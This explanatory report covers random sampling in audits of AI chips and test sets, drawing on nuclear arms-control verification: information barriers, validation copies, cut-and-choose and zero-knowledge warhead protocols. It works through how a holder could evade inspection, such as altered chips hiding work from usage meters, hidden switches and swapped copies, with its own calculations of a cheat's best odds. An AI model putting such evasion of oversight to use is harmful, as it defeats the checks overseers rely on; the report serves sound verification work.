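# Random Sampling and Witnessed Selection in Audits of AI Chips and Test Sets

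## The problem of checking what its owner controls

Random inspection checks a large collection of similar things by examining a few that nobody could have predicted. Suppose a company declares that a data centre holds 100,000 identical accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large AI models, and an outside inspector wants to know whether they all match the declared design. The inspector can be sure about a chip only by taking it apart, which destroys it, and has the money and laboratory time to do this for perhaps 300. The other 99,700 stay in their racks, under the company's control. Writers on the subject call the company and the inspector the host and monitor, or the prover and verifier. This report calls them the holder and the inspector, and calls the full set of chips the stock.

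Suppose also that the holder has altered 1,000 of the chips, say by adding a circuit that hides part of their work from a usage meter. If it knows which 300 the inspector will open, it can put clean chips in those 300 places and leave the altered ones elsewhere. The inspector's findings will then be accurate for those 300 chips but useless as evidence about the rest. The holder can predict the choice without a spy if the inspector always starts with the racks nearest the door or favors round serial numbers.

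If the inspector instead chooses at random, after the holder has presented the stock and lost access to it, cleaning up only 300 chips no longer works, because any 300 might be drawn. The holder can clean up all 1,000, which is what the inspector wanted, or gamble on the draw, but a random 300 will include at least one of the altered chips in about 95 draws out of 100. A random choice is also safer than a secret list, because a list can be leaked or sold, and a choice that hasn't been made yet can't be. The timing matters, because an inspector who draws the numbers on Monday and collects the chips on Friday gives the holder four days to swap them.

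The reasoning is older than AI chips. *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* (MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, Los Alamos National Laboratory) applied it to the equipment that inspectors use to measure nuclear material. If neither party knows beforehand which copy of a device will be used and which will go to a laboratory, it is hard to tamper with only the copy that will be used. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, Sandia National Laboratories, 2007), a set of slides, listed random selection next to "blind buys", in which the parties buy hardware and software anonymously so that an adversary cannot tell which units to alter.

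### What each side needs

An unpredictable choice determines which items the inspector will examine, but the holder may still be unable to let anyone examine them. Arms control has faced an unusually clear case of this problem. A state declares that a sealed container holds, for example, more than an agreed mass of plutonium, and a visiting inspector has to confirm this without seeing anything classified. If the container holds nuclear waste or spent fuel, both sides can read the same gamma and neutron detectors together, but if it holds a weapon component, the readings themselves are secret.

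The engineers' answer was an information barrier, which surrounds the item and the electronics with layers of hardware, software and procedure that keep the readings inside. The barrier reveals only the answers to yes-or-no questions that the parties agreed on beforehand, such as whether nuclear material is present, whether its mass is above the threshold, and whether the uranium is enriched beyond a certain level. A lamp on a panel shows green or red for each. But the inspector is looking at a green lamp in the holder's building, on equipment the holder controls, and a lamp wired straight to a battery would look the same. MacArthur and colleagues remark that the barrier is as good at keeping the inspector from any evidence that could confirm the declaration as it is at protecting the holder's secrets.

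The two needs have standard names. Tolk defines authentication, which benefits the inspector, as the procedures for verifying that equipment works as specified and that nobody has modified it in a way that compromises the results. Certification covers the procedures that the owner of the measured items uses to verify that the equipment does not reveal sensitive information.

In practice they get in each other's way. Running the device on known samples to see whether it gives right answers is the obvious way to authenticate it, but Tolk warns that such tests will not find a "hidden switch", a feature that makes the equipment behave during testing and falsify its results in real use. So the inspector wants to open the device, X-ray it, and preferably take it home. Once it has measured a secret item the holder cannot agree to that, because the device may have kept some trace of what it measured.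 The holder, for its part, wants to check for radio emissions, stray signals on cables, even sound, and for indirect clues as well: a short counting time would give away a strong radiation source. Having satisfied itself, it allows only people it trusts to be alone with the equipment. From the inspector's point of view those are the hours in which somebody could install a switch. (Random selection offers a partial way out, in which the inspector dismantles a twin of the device and never touches the one that saw the secret.)

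An AI chip is in some ways harder to inspect than the measuring device, because the chip under suspicion also handles secrets. A new chip contains little that is secret beyond its maker's design, but a chip in use processes model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and customers' material. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a "transparency-security tradeoff" that is most acute where even basic facts, such as the number and location of computers, could reveal something of strategic value. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the same tradeoff the central political challenge for some of the agreements it examines. The Board also thinks that rival states would have to audit hardware and software jointly before any of them could believe that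 there were no secret backdoors. A backdoor could allow the chip's holder to hide work from an inspector, or a hostile inspector to steal a model.

### Hashes, commitments and draws

Hashes can remove some of the distrust. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from data of any length. The same data always give the same hash, the slightest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a hash to the data or to find two inputs with the same hash. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the word "hello" gives a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Two people can therefore check whether they hold the same file, however long it is, by comparing 64 characters.

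A commitment uses a hash to fix a piece of information now and reveal it later. For example, the owner of a multiple-choice test may want to prove after the test that the correct answer to question 7 was always B. Publishing the hash of "B" alone would give the answer away, because anyone could hash A, B, C and D and see which one matched. So the owner joins B to a long random string, publishes the hash of the two together, and keeps the string private. After the test, the owner reveals both, and anyone can recompute the hash to check it. Until then outsiders learn nothing about the answer, and the owner cannot change it without producing a different hash. A data centre operator can commit in the same way to its list of 100,000 serial numbers before the inspector draws any, so it cannot later deny that a chip it wants to hide was on the list.

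The draw is normally made without replacement, so no item can come up twice. If an inspector takes three balls from a bag of ten, each numbered for a different chip, there are 120 equally likely sets of three, and any given chip has a 30% chance of being in the set. If the inspector put each ball back before taking the next, that chance would fall to about 27%, because the same chip could be drawn more than once. Replacement is rarely an option when inspection is destructive. Tolk notes that a device sent to the laboratory never returns to operational use.

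Opinion polls use random sampling to estimate a rate. A buyer deciding how many spare chips to order can do the same, since if 3 chips out of a random 300 are faulty, roughly 1% of the stock is probably faulty. An inspector looking for any violation at all needs to find only one altered chip, so the sample must be large enough to give a good chance of including one. If the holder has altered just 10 of the 100,000 chips, a random sample of 300 will miss all ten about 97% of the time. The inspector's estimated rate of zero will then be off by only a hundredth of a percentage point, but the search will have failed. How many items to draw therefore depends on the smallest number of altered ones that would do harm.

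### Devices, records and test questions

An inspector might sample other things besides chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide verification into checking a party's declared uses of computing power and checking that there are no others. Checking the declared uses includes confirming that models and outputs were produced as claimed and that evaluation results are genuine. Opening chips helps with these checks only indirectly, by showing whether the machines can be trusted.

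An inspector checks a device by comparing it with its design. Engineers produce a chip's layout from code, and Baker and colleagues list checking whether a scan of the layout matches that code as an open research problem. Even a properly random sample is of limited use if the laboratory cannot recognise an altered chip.

Records are logs of what the devices computed. The inspector can pick a few entries, rerun those computations on a small cluster that both sides trust, and check whether the results match. The rerun destroys nothing, but it needs the holder's model and data, so the confidentiality problem returns in full. Baker and colleagues also see a risk that a holder could design code and data specifically to fool a partial rerun. Sampling the log also cannot reveal computations that the holder never logged. To detect those, Baker and colleagues would compare the total declared work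 with physical measurements such as the data centre's power draw.

This report covers test sets as well as chips because much of what the public knows about AI systems consists of test scores. Some test owners keep their questions private so that developers cannot train on them. An outsider who wants to know whether such a test is sound might read 50 of its 2,000 questions. The owner can no longer count on those questions being secret, so reading them uses them up, much as cutting open a chip uses up the chip. Random selection can also be applied when testing an AI system. If the examiner draws each test afresh from a large bank of questions, the developer cannot prepare the system for only the questions it will face.

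### Who the inspector is

The inspector is usually called a "third party", a term that covers very different relationships. When the inspector is a rival state, there may be no third party. Harack and colleagues describe a Prover, which tries to show that it is keeping an agreement, and a Verifier, which examines the evidence. They note that some agreements require each state to be both at once. Each will then suspect the other of cheating as Prover and spying as Verifier. The UN Scientific Advisory Board finds mechanisms built into the hardware attractive partly because an auditor everyone trusts may be hard to find.

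A hired auditor has the opposite weakness of being too close to the holder. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large AI developer chooses and pays its own auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. While the bill was before the legislature, CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported that its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, expected the auditors to come from small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private firms would be making "highly subjective determinations" without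 national standards. Readers of the audit have to trust that the auditor did not settle for whatever the developer found convenient to show. If the auditor draws items by a public rule, using random numbers that anyone can look up afterwards, readers can at least check the selection themselves, which makes them witnesses to the draw even if they were not present.

A public body, such as a national regulator or an international inspectorate, does not depend on the holder for payment and may have legal powers to demand access. But citizens may think it too friendly to industry, and a foreign government has little reason to accept a national regulator's word about companies in the regulator's own country.

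Demand for outside checks grew quickly in 2026. Illinois became the first US state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains models with over 10²⁶ operations must have an audit every year. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and report its methodology afterwards, but the Act has no rule for how the auditor chooses what to examine. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to work with an external auditor or evaluator, but according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the document specifies neither a common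 government-appointed auditor nor a single testing methodology. The same month, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Its aims, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described them in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, are to avoid misreading each other, compare notes on how to test advanced models, leave the final judgment to humans and open a direct line for warnings about serious incidents. They do not include inspection. Bessent later said that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this, so an inspector has no text to check compliance against.

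## Inspecting one copy to vouch for another

Even with a written agreement, the two sides would have to settle who gets the last private look at the measuring device. Just before it goes near a secret item, the holder wants to search it for leaks and the inspector wants to search it for tampering. Anyone left alone with the device can change it, so whoever searches first can no longer rely on what they found.

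In 2010 MacArthur and colleagues proposed using more than one device to work around this. The holder presents several copies that it declares identical. The inspector picks one at random to make the measurement and another at random, the validation copy, to examine later in its own laboratory. Because the two copies are the same, the inspector treats its findings on the validation copy as applying to the copy in use.

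The holder presents the copies, so it can search every one for leaks before an inspector touches any. The two random picks benefit the inspector and pose little risk to the holder, because the copy that leaves the country has never been near a secret item and the copy that measures the secret item stays behind. The inspector must make both picks before the measurement, since the holder will not release a copy that has measured a secret item. The picks must also come after the holder has presented the copies, or it could build a clean copy for inspection and an altered one for the measurement. The inspector trusts the measuring copy based on an examination of the other, so that trust is only as justified as the claim that the two copies match.

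### The six-step version

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, built the draw into a longer procedure. They proposed it as an alternative to the traditional approach, in which one side designs and builds the equipment and the other then has to convince itself that the equipment is sound. In most inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the inspectors bring a device and the host certifies it. In some later designs for measuring weapon components, the host built the device and the inspector's chance to authenticate it was, in the authors' words, "often very constrained".

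1. The two sides design the device together, build and test it together as far as they can, and each keep a reference copy. This reassures both, since neither can slip in a part that the other does not understand. It has to come first because the laboratory will later need an agreed design to compare things with.
2. The holder certifies several finished copies. It is now satisfied with all of them and need not care which one the inspector draws. If it certified after the draw instead, it would be alone with the copy that it knew was going to make the measurement.
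3. The inspector draws one copy for the visit and one or more to take home. The remaining copies go into storage as spares, under both sides' seals. This reassures the inspector, which no longer depends on the holder's choice.
4. The inspector examines the copies it took home, by any test it likes. The simplest, which the authors think could be very useful, is to check whether the hardware exactly matches the documented design. The holder has no secrets in these copies to protect.
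5. Both sides test the copy that will make the measurement, in the holder's building and probably shortly before the visit. This again reassures the inspector, because a perfect twin in a distant laboratory is no proof that this particular device works today.
6. They measure the secret item. The inspector cannot count on seeing the inside of the device after that, so every check it wanted had to come earlier or take place on another copy.

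The joint test is weaker than it sounds. A realistic test object would contain several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the test has to take place on the holder's premises. MacArthur and colleagues found it hard to imagine how an inspector could put a known standard into the device without the holder knowing which standard it was, so a hidden switch could go unnoticed. They suggest a generator of artificial pulses as another way to exercise the equipment, but it would not test the detectors. Most of the inspector's assurance therefore has to come from the laboratory and from the draw that decided what the laboratory received.

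When the authors wrote, this was still a proposal. Joint development had been only partly demonstrated, in a project on a Russian measuring system called AVNG. The authors noted that people often invoked random selection, but that its "operational practicalities are not well understood" and that carrying it to extremes could be cumbersome and expensive.

### Four premises

Inspecting one copy supports a conclusion about the other only if the copies were alike when drawn, the holder could not predict the draw, both drawn copies stayed unchanged afterwards, and the inspection would detect tampering.

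One premise is that the copies are alike. If the inspector already knew this, it would not need to choose at random, and any copy would do, even one the holder picked. Random selection gives the inspector a reason to believe the copies are alike, because a holder that makes them different cannot predict which ones the inspector will take. Without that reason, a clean validation copy is evidence only about itself. Copies can also differ by accident. If two of them contain parts from different factories and one factory's parts are faulty, taking apart the good copy will not reveal the fault in the other.

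As in the chip audit, a holder that can foresee the draw can always cheat without being caught. It needs to know only which copies will go to the laboratory, or which copy will make the measurement, since it can then alter that one alone.

Even after a fair draw, the holder can cheat by altering or swapping a copy. It can present a clean stock, wait for the draw, and then alter the measuring copy in its own building. Or it can alter the whole stock beforehand and swap the validation copy for a clean one on the way to the airport. MacArthur and colleagues expected custody to be hardest to maintain when the measuring equipment is large and stands in the holder's facility, many miles from the border. In the six-step procedure, the inspector must watch over the measuring copy from the draw until the measurement, and the validation copy until it reaches the laboratory. The holder must also be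 sure that nobody has planted anything in the measuring copy since the holder certified it.

If the laboratory cannot recognise tampering, the holder can alter every copy in the same way, without needing luck in the draw or access to the copies afterwards. MacArthur and colleagues base the method on the inspector's ability, "or perceived ability", to validate a copy completely, and they think complete reverse engineering is possible with enough time and access. A holder that overrates the laboratory may decide not to tamper even when the laboratory would miss it, but a holder that has found an undetectable alteration can use it without fear of any draw. Complete reverse engineering was a reasonable hope for a neutron counter, but it is much less certain for an AI chip with tens of billions of transistors.

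For these reasons, the method's proponents warned against treating it as a "panacea". MacArthur and colleagues wrote that selection by itself is not an authentication technique. The original questions about hardware and software remain, but "they are transferred in time and space", so the inspector can study them in its own building for as long as it likes, instead of for a few supervised hours in the holder's. They thought this transfer could be very important. However, it requires custody, which the inspector would hardly need if it could examine the measuring device on site just before use. They therefore list random selection as one of several tools, including cooperative design and functional testing.

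They also concluded that designers should build the equipment out of modules. Their example is a neutron detector made of six polyethylene slabs. The inspector can draw one slab and take it home, and a slab is easier to ship and cheaper to duplicate than the whole detector. They argue that once inspectors can examine an item at leisure in their own laboratory, its size matters more to them than its complexity. But the modules must not be too small, because people lose track of small things during a draw.

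### The holder's best odds

The Los Alamos papers do not estimate how often a cheating holder would succeed. The 2012 procedure assumes that both parties are committed to their agreement, and MacArthur and colleagues set aside the case where one is not. The calculations below are therefore this report's own. They assume that the holder cannot predict the draw, that nobody touches the drawn copies afterwards, and that inspection always detects tampering. The holder can cheat only by making the copies different from one another.

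Say the stock is large and the holder alters a fraction *f* of it. The inspector uses one copy and validates *v* others. The holder succeeds if the copy in use is altered, which has probability *f*, and all the validation copies are clean, which has probability (1 − *f*)^*v*. Its chance of success is the product:

*f*(1 − *f*)^*v*

A holder that alters very few copies will probably waste the effort, because the one in use will be clean, but if it alters many, one of them will probably end up in the laboratory. The chance that the copy in use is altered and all *v* validation copies are clean is greatest when the altered fraction of the stock is *f* = 1/(*v* + 1). A holder that knows there will be three validation copies therefore does best to alter a quarter of the stock.

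| Validation copies | Best fraction to alter | Cheat succeeds | Inspector catches it | All drawn copies are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 10.5% | 58% | 32% |
| 9 | 1/10 | 3.9% | 61% | 35% |

Extra validation copies help, but slowly. Going from one to nine takes nine times the laboratory work and makes the cheat about six and a half times less likely to succeed. Beyond that, halving the holder's chance takes roughly twice as many copies, and getting it below 1% takes 37. Progress is slow because the holder adapts by altering less of the stock. If it kept altering half the stock against nine validation copies, it would succeed about once in a thousand tries. Altering only a tenth makes it forty times as likely to succeed.

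This is harder for the inspector than the chip audit, in which the holder had altered 1,000 chips and the inspector needed to find only one. A measuring device produces its result on its own, so the holder needs only one altered copy, as long as it is the one used for the measurement.

The results also depend heavily on the assumption that the laboratory is perfect. If it misses half of the altered copies it examines, the holder's best chance doubles, to 50% with one validation copy and about 21% with three. Three such examinations are then only slightly better for the inspector than one perfect examination, which would limit the holder's chance to 25%.

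A larger stock also lowers the holder's chance of cheating successfully. If the holder presents only as many copies as the inspector will draw, it can alter exactly one and know that the inspector will either use it or open it. Its chance of success is then 1/(*v* + 1), which is 50% with one validation copy and 10% with nine. When the stock is large, those chances fall to 25% and 3.9%. The spares that the six-step procedure puts into sealed storage therefore help the inspector even if nobody unpacks them.

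### Cut-and-choose

Cryptographers arrived at the same method for checking data and call it cut-and-choose, after the old way of sharing a cake, where one child cuts and the other chooses. Zhu, Huang and colleagues describe its general form in *The Cut-and-Choose Game and its Application to Cryptographic Protocols*. One party makes several versions of something, and the other checks a random few and uses the rest.

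The method is popular when two parties want to compute a joint result from their private data without showing each other the data, for example to find out which of two companies has lower costs. One party encodes the calculation as a "garbled circuit", a scrambled program that the other can run but not read. The program might do something else, such as send back the private data of the party running it. Opening the circuit would show what it does, but would also reveal the scrambling that protects the maker's data. So the maker prepares several circuits, and the other party opens some at random and runs only ones that stayed closed. An opened circuit differs from a validation copy only in that making another takes almost no effort.

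In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell asked how much checking is enough against a cheat who minds being caught, such as a company, institution or government that will cheat if it can do so quietly but cannot risk the embarrassment of exposure. They measure a protocol's strength by its "deterrence factor", the smallest probability with which the honest side detects an attempt to cheat. The factor is 1/2 when one of two circuits is opened, and 9/10 when nine of ten are. These are the same odds as for the small stock above, expressed as the inspector's chance of catching a cheat. Cryptographers more often demand that a cheat have practically no chance of success, but Aumann and Lindell argue that in many real settings a fair chance of exposure is enough and takes far less computation.

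A penalty also helps the arms inspector deter cheating (the arithmetic is again this report's own). Suppose the holder of the large stock weighs its gain from a successful cheat against the penalty if the inspector catches it. If it alters a small fraction *f* of the copies, it succeeds about *f* of the time and the inspector catches it about *v* times as often. Cheating then loses on average once the penalty exceeds the gain divided by *v*, and altering more copies does not change that. With one validation copy the penalty has to exceed the whole gain, but with nine it need only exceed a ninth of it. Extra copies therefore do more to deter a holder that faces a penalty than the slow fall in its odds of success suggests.

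In the four-step version, the laboratory examines the validation copy "at a later date". If the holder has already benefited from a false measurement by then and can keep the benefit, it may as well alter every copy and accept that it will be caught. No number of validation copies will prevent this unless the penalty exceeds the whole gain. Waiting for the laboratory's result before acting on the measurement would close this gap but add some delay.

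Zhu and colleagues model this as a game between maker and checker, and find that the checker often does best to keep secret how many copies it will open. In one common protocol, the checker runs several circuits and accepts the majority result, so a maker that knows how many will be run can produce just enough bad ones to change that result. An inspector who uses only one device, however, can announce the sample size in advance without any disadvantage, as long as the choice of copies stays unpredictable. If the inspector tossed a coin between one validation copy and nine, the holder's best chance of cheating undetected would be about one in eight. Always taking five, the same number on average, would reduce it to about one in fifteen.

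### Choosing at the last minute

An information barrier lets a device record a secret and then hides the record. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed not recording the secret at all. A zero-knowledge protocol is an exchange that convinces one party that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is that a warhead presented for dismantling is the same as a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

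They explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold equal numbers of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, choosing a large random number for each pair and putting that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles. If the buckets in each pair match, Alice pours one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts those too. Equal totals mean the bags held equal numbers, but Bob can't work out what that number was because he never knew how many marbles were already in the buckets. This is a cut-and-choose protocol, though they don't call it that. If the bags are unequal, Alice can prepare one unequal pair to offset the difference, but there is only a one in ten chance that Bob leaves that pair for last.

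The warhead version uses neutrons instead of marbles. The inspector looks at bubble detectors, which are tubes of liquid in which passing neutrons leave visible bubbles. Neutrons shone through a warhead onto fresh detectors would produce a picture of its design. So the holder first exposes the detectors in private to the complement of that picture, with many bubbles where the warhead will let few neutrons through and few where it will let many through. After the real exposure, the two patterns add up to the count the detectors would have shown with nothing in the way. That count is the same everywhere, so the inspector sees a flat field with some random noise.

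A holder with a fake warhead could preload detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the holder must prepare the detectors before the inspector chooses which set goes with the reference and which with the item under test. If the two items differ, the holder has an even chance of a lucky match in each round. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. Halving the holder's chance of escaping detection each round gives just under 97% after five.

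Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the technique in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. In place of warheads, they used two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under an aluminium hood, and they recorded the neutrons with seven bubble detectors. When the test object matched the reference, the counts varied around the agreed total of about 1,200 bubbles as expected from chance. Reversing the pattern of cubes from left to right, adding a steel cube or removing one all produced clear deviations. Replacing one steel cube with an aluminium one produced a deviation that would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. They thought this result called for a stricter criterion or repeated tests. The experiment supports the principle, but it used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it doesn't establish how small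 a change in a real warhead the technique could detect.

Their protocol also includes an ordinary Los Alamos draw. The holder makes a set of detectors, and the inspector chooses some to use in the inspection and can take the others home to check their calibration.

Philippe and colleagues also worked out the odds for larger groups. Suppose the holder presents one genuine reference and nine fakes, with one preload to suit the reference and nine to suit the fakes. Everything matches if the inspector happens to put the genuine preload on the reference, which has a one in ten chance. Suppose also that a mismatch passes as noise 10% of the time. The holder then escapes detection with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.19, which they thought might be enough to deter it. A second independent round would bring this below 4%. A single fake among ten items gives the holder the same odds as nine, because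 both cases depend on where one odd preload ends up. With five fakes, the chance of a perfect match would be only one in 252.

Specialists at Sandia National Laboratories had meanwhile reviewed the proposal at a one-day exercise in September 2014. MacArthur of Los Alamos took part, having already joined an earlier effort by the protocol's designers to find holes in it. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) distinguish the preloaded detectors from the inspector's delayed choice, two ideas that the designers had presented as one. They considered the choice one of the more important parts of the proposal, although the designers had not emphasised it. It gives the inspector a role in a measurement that the holder otherwise owns, and it works with any detector sensitive to the relevant properties. In a shorter account, *Zero Knowledge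 Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues conclude that last-minute selection could be a valuable part of a verification regime and could reduce the need to authenticate equipment.

Marleau and colleagues were less impressed by the analogy with cryptography, which in their view "breaks down quickly". Software can repeat a challenge thousands of times with almost no effort. A neutron exposure may take from tens of minutes to hours, and they doubted that anyone would make many more than a few dozen per object. A real object can also fail because it stood slightly out of line with the detectors, whereas a software test fails only if somebody cheats. Such a failure reveals information about the warhead, because the counts no longer cancel out and part of the preload, a picture of the warhead in reverse, shows through. Very small misalignments could leak the design gradually over many inspections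 even if every test passed.

To protect sensitive information, the holder could look at the detectors first and withhold any that reveal it. Marleau and colleagues point out that this weakens the inspector's choice, since the holder could also withhold results that would expose it. Glaser and Goldston proposed a commitment made without computers to address this. Somebody photographs the detectors blind and leaves the film undeveloped. The holder then examines the detectors in private, and if it agrees to release them, the inspector compares them with the developed photographs to check that nothing has changed. This prevents the holder from altering a result, but it can still refuse to release one.

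Sandia's most serious objection is that repeated matches show only that the items are the same, and empty containers would match one another too. To establish that the items are warheads, the inspector needs good reason to believe that at least one is genuine, and that one has to be available at every inspection under unbroken custody. Marleau and colleagues saw no way around this. Taking the reference from a deployed missile may help, but the holder could have planted a fake there. Marleau and colleagues suggest that the inspector pick several warheads at random from a large missile field and test whether they match one another, since a holder passing off fakes would have had to install them throughout the field. They also considered letting the inspector bring an object that ought to fail, to show that the equipment was really measuring something. But a failed test exposes part of the preload,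 so this would first require a way to report the failure without revealing the design.

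## What makes copies equivalent, and what keeps them so

Matching detectors may all have the same hidden switch, and matching warheads may all be fakes, so an inspector needs to know what kind of likeness a random draw depends on. MacArthur and colleagues put "identical" in quotation marks when they described the method in 2010, but did not define it. For hardware, the copies in a stock are equivalent if they share one design, come from one production process, and have no mark that lets the holder keep altered copies from being drawn.

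The design here means the complete documents: circuit diagrams, board layouts, parts lists and firmware (the code stored in the device). Two counters with the same model number but different firmware do not share a design. The production process includes where the parts came from and who assembled them. *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) sets out requirements for equipment that Russia was to build and American inspectors were to rely on at a plutonium store at Mayak. The requirements include the purchase history of every component, with lot numbers and production runs. An inspector could use that history to see, for instance, that half the devices contain memory chips from a different factory.

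A holder that has altered some copies will always know which ones, because it can write down their serial numbers. This does no harm as long as the holder can't use that knowledge to influence the draw. It could do so by pushing the altered copies to the back of the table when the inspector picks by hand, or by declaring a drawn copy damaged and offering another, if the rules allow that. The condition about marks requires only that an altered copy be exactly as likely to be drawn as a clean one.

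No two devices are exactly alike. Radiation detectors of the same model, for example, vary slightly in how strongly they respond. The two sides therefore have to agree beforehand which differences are harmless.

### One device, one batch or every copy

How much a random draw helps depends on how widespread the tampering is. Suppose an inspector picks ten devices at random from a stock of 100 and sends them to a laboratory that never misses an alteration. If the holder has altered a single device, the sample has a one in ten chance of including it. That is a weak check, but the holder is even less likely to benefit, because the altered device has only a one in a hundred chance of being drawn to make the measurement.

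If somebody has altered a whole batch, perhaps by bribing one shift at the factory, ten devices drawn at random will include at least one altered device 67% of the time. If the inspector instead draws one device from each batch, they are certain to catch the bad batch, and no less likely to catch a single altered device. This method relies on batch records, which the holder may have written. The most damaging false record would spread the ten altered devices evenly over the ten supposed batches, but even that would only lower the inspector's chance of catching at least one to 65%.

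Tolk recommends buying critical parts such as microprocessors from a single lot where practical, to simplify inspection. An inspector who opens one part then learns more about the others, but an adversary with access to that lot could tamper with the whole stock.

A flaw in the shared design is in every copy, so choosing copies unpredictably or choosing more of them doesn't help find it. The laboratory also won't find it by comparing copies with one another, or with the documents if they contain the same flaw. In Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, the software in every car of an affected model detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. A regulator could have drawn cars at random from showrooms all year, given them the standard test, and passed every one.

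Somebody has to study the design itself to find a flaw like that. Geelhood and colleagues would have the inspector's experts compile the source code themselves and require the result to match the program in the device exactly. They would prefer a device with no operating system, and they want its builders to disable every unused port. A hidden switch might respond to a radio signal, how long someone holds down a button, or the weight of a container. These checks and precautions are expensive. Geelhood and colleagues observe that an inspector who cannot establish that the equipment is credible would spend less by trusting the holder's declaration about the plutonium.

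### Parts that nobody prepared

The inspector has less to worry about if the parts come from suppliers who don't know what they are for, rather than from the holder. Blind buys, the anonymous purchases on Tolk's list, are the most direct way to arrange this. Tolk would extend them to compilers, the programs that turn source code into code a machine can run, and would buy enough processors and memory chips to last the whole inspection regime. Inspectors would then compare devices, by eye, X-ray or microscope, with a "golden copy" bought through a trusted channel. If the parts are bought at the outset, an adversary will have had less chance to learn about the inspections, but the parts must then be stored for years.

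The seller of a specialised part may have so few customers that it can guess who placed an anonymous order, and anyone who learns the delivery address can intercept the parcel and swap its contents. An anonymous purchase also reassures only the party that makes it. If the inspector buys the parts, the holder can't be sure that the inspector didn't tamper with them before handing them over. Data centres buy AI chips by the tens of thousands from a handful of makers, so these purchases can't be anonymous, though an inspector could still buy its own test instruments this way.

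Very common parts make it harder for a seller to guess what they will be used for. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, built a counter for warhead inspections from about 500 resistors, capacitors, transistors and similar parts, each roughly a centimetre in size. It has no processor or firmware. A beam of neutrons passes through the object, and each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies. Lower-energy neutrons travel more slowly, so the circuit can select an energy by counting only the neutrons that arrive within an agreed time window. It never records a full spectrum. In a test, its counts distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium, standing in for a genuine warhead, from plates of depleted uranium. The raw detector signal passes through only 15 of the parts, so the warhead's holder can concentrate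 its search for leaks there. The inspector can X-ray any part, test it on a bench or break it open.

Two of the transistor types, the 2N3904 and 2N3906, are sold in bulk to hobbyists. To reach the few that end up in a warhead inspection, a saboteur at the factory would have to alter an enormous number of them, and other customers might notice. But transistors shipped to an inspectorate can be singled out, and Kowitt and colleagues concede that somebody could still slip in a bad part during fabrication or shipping. They don't specify how the parties would establish where the parts came from, and expect treaty negotiators to settle it. Their argument also covers only the circuit board, not the detector, the high-voltage supply, the cables or the link to the neutron generator.

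Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, chose parts made before anyone thought of using them for such inspections. Their prototype is an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, whose 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one. They find it implausible that anyone making processors forty years ago planted a still-undiscovered weakness that would defeat a warhead detector nobody had yet designed. They also argue that such a slow machine leaves very little room for a hidden program, and their own software takes up about 4,000 bytes. Over 150 measurements of each, the computer still clearly separated a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium added. They estimate that a real inspection would need two to three minutes per measurement.

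The argument from age works only if the chip is old. A company in the United States still makes the 6502, and total production may have reached ten billion, so a new, altered chip could pass for an old one. The original design files are not available, but enthusiasts have reconstructed the whole circuit from photographs of the chip. Kütt and Glaser suggest checking chips against this reconstruction with high-resolution X-ray microscopy, or confirming their age directly. An inspector who could check every transistor with X-ray microscopy would have much less need to rely on a chip's age. The argument also does not cover the prototype's two expansion cards, which Kütt and Glaser designed themselves to power the detector and digitise its signal.

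### Keeping a copy unchanged after the draw

Even a perfect history doesn't make a part trustworthy if someone can swap it later. Under New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors had to send their equipment to the host country 30 days before an inspection, and between uses it was stored in a building the host controlled. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the host's access to the equipment as a prime opportunity for tampering.

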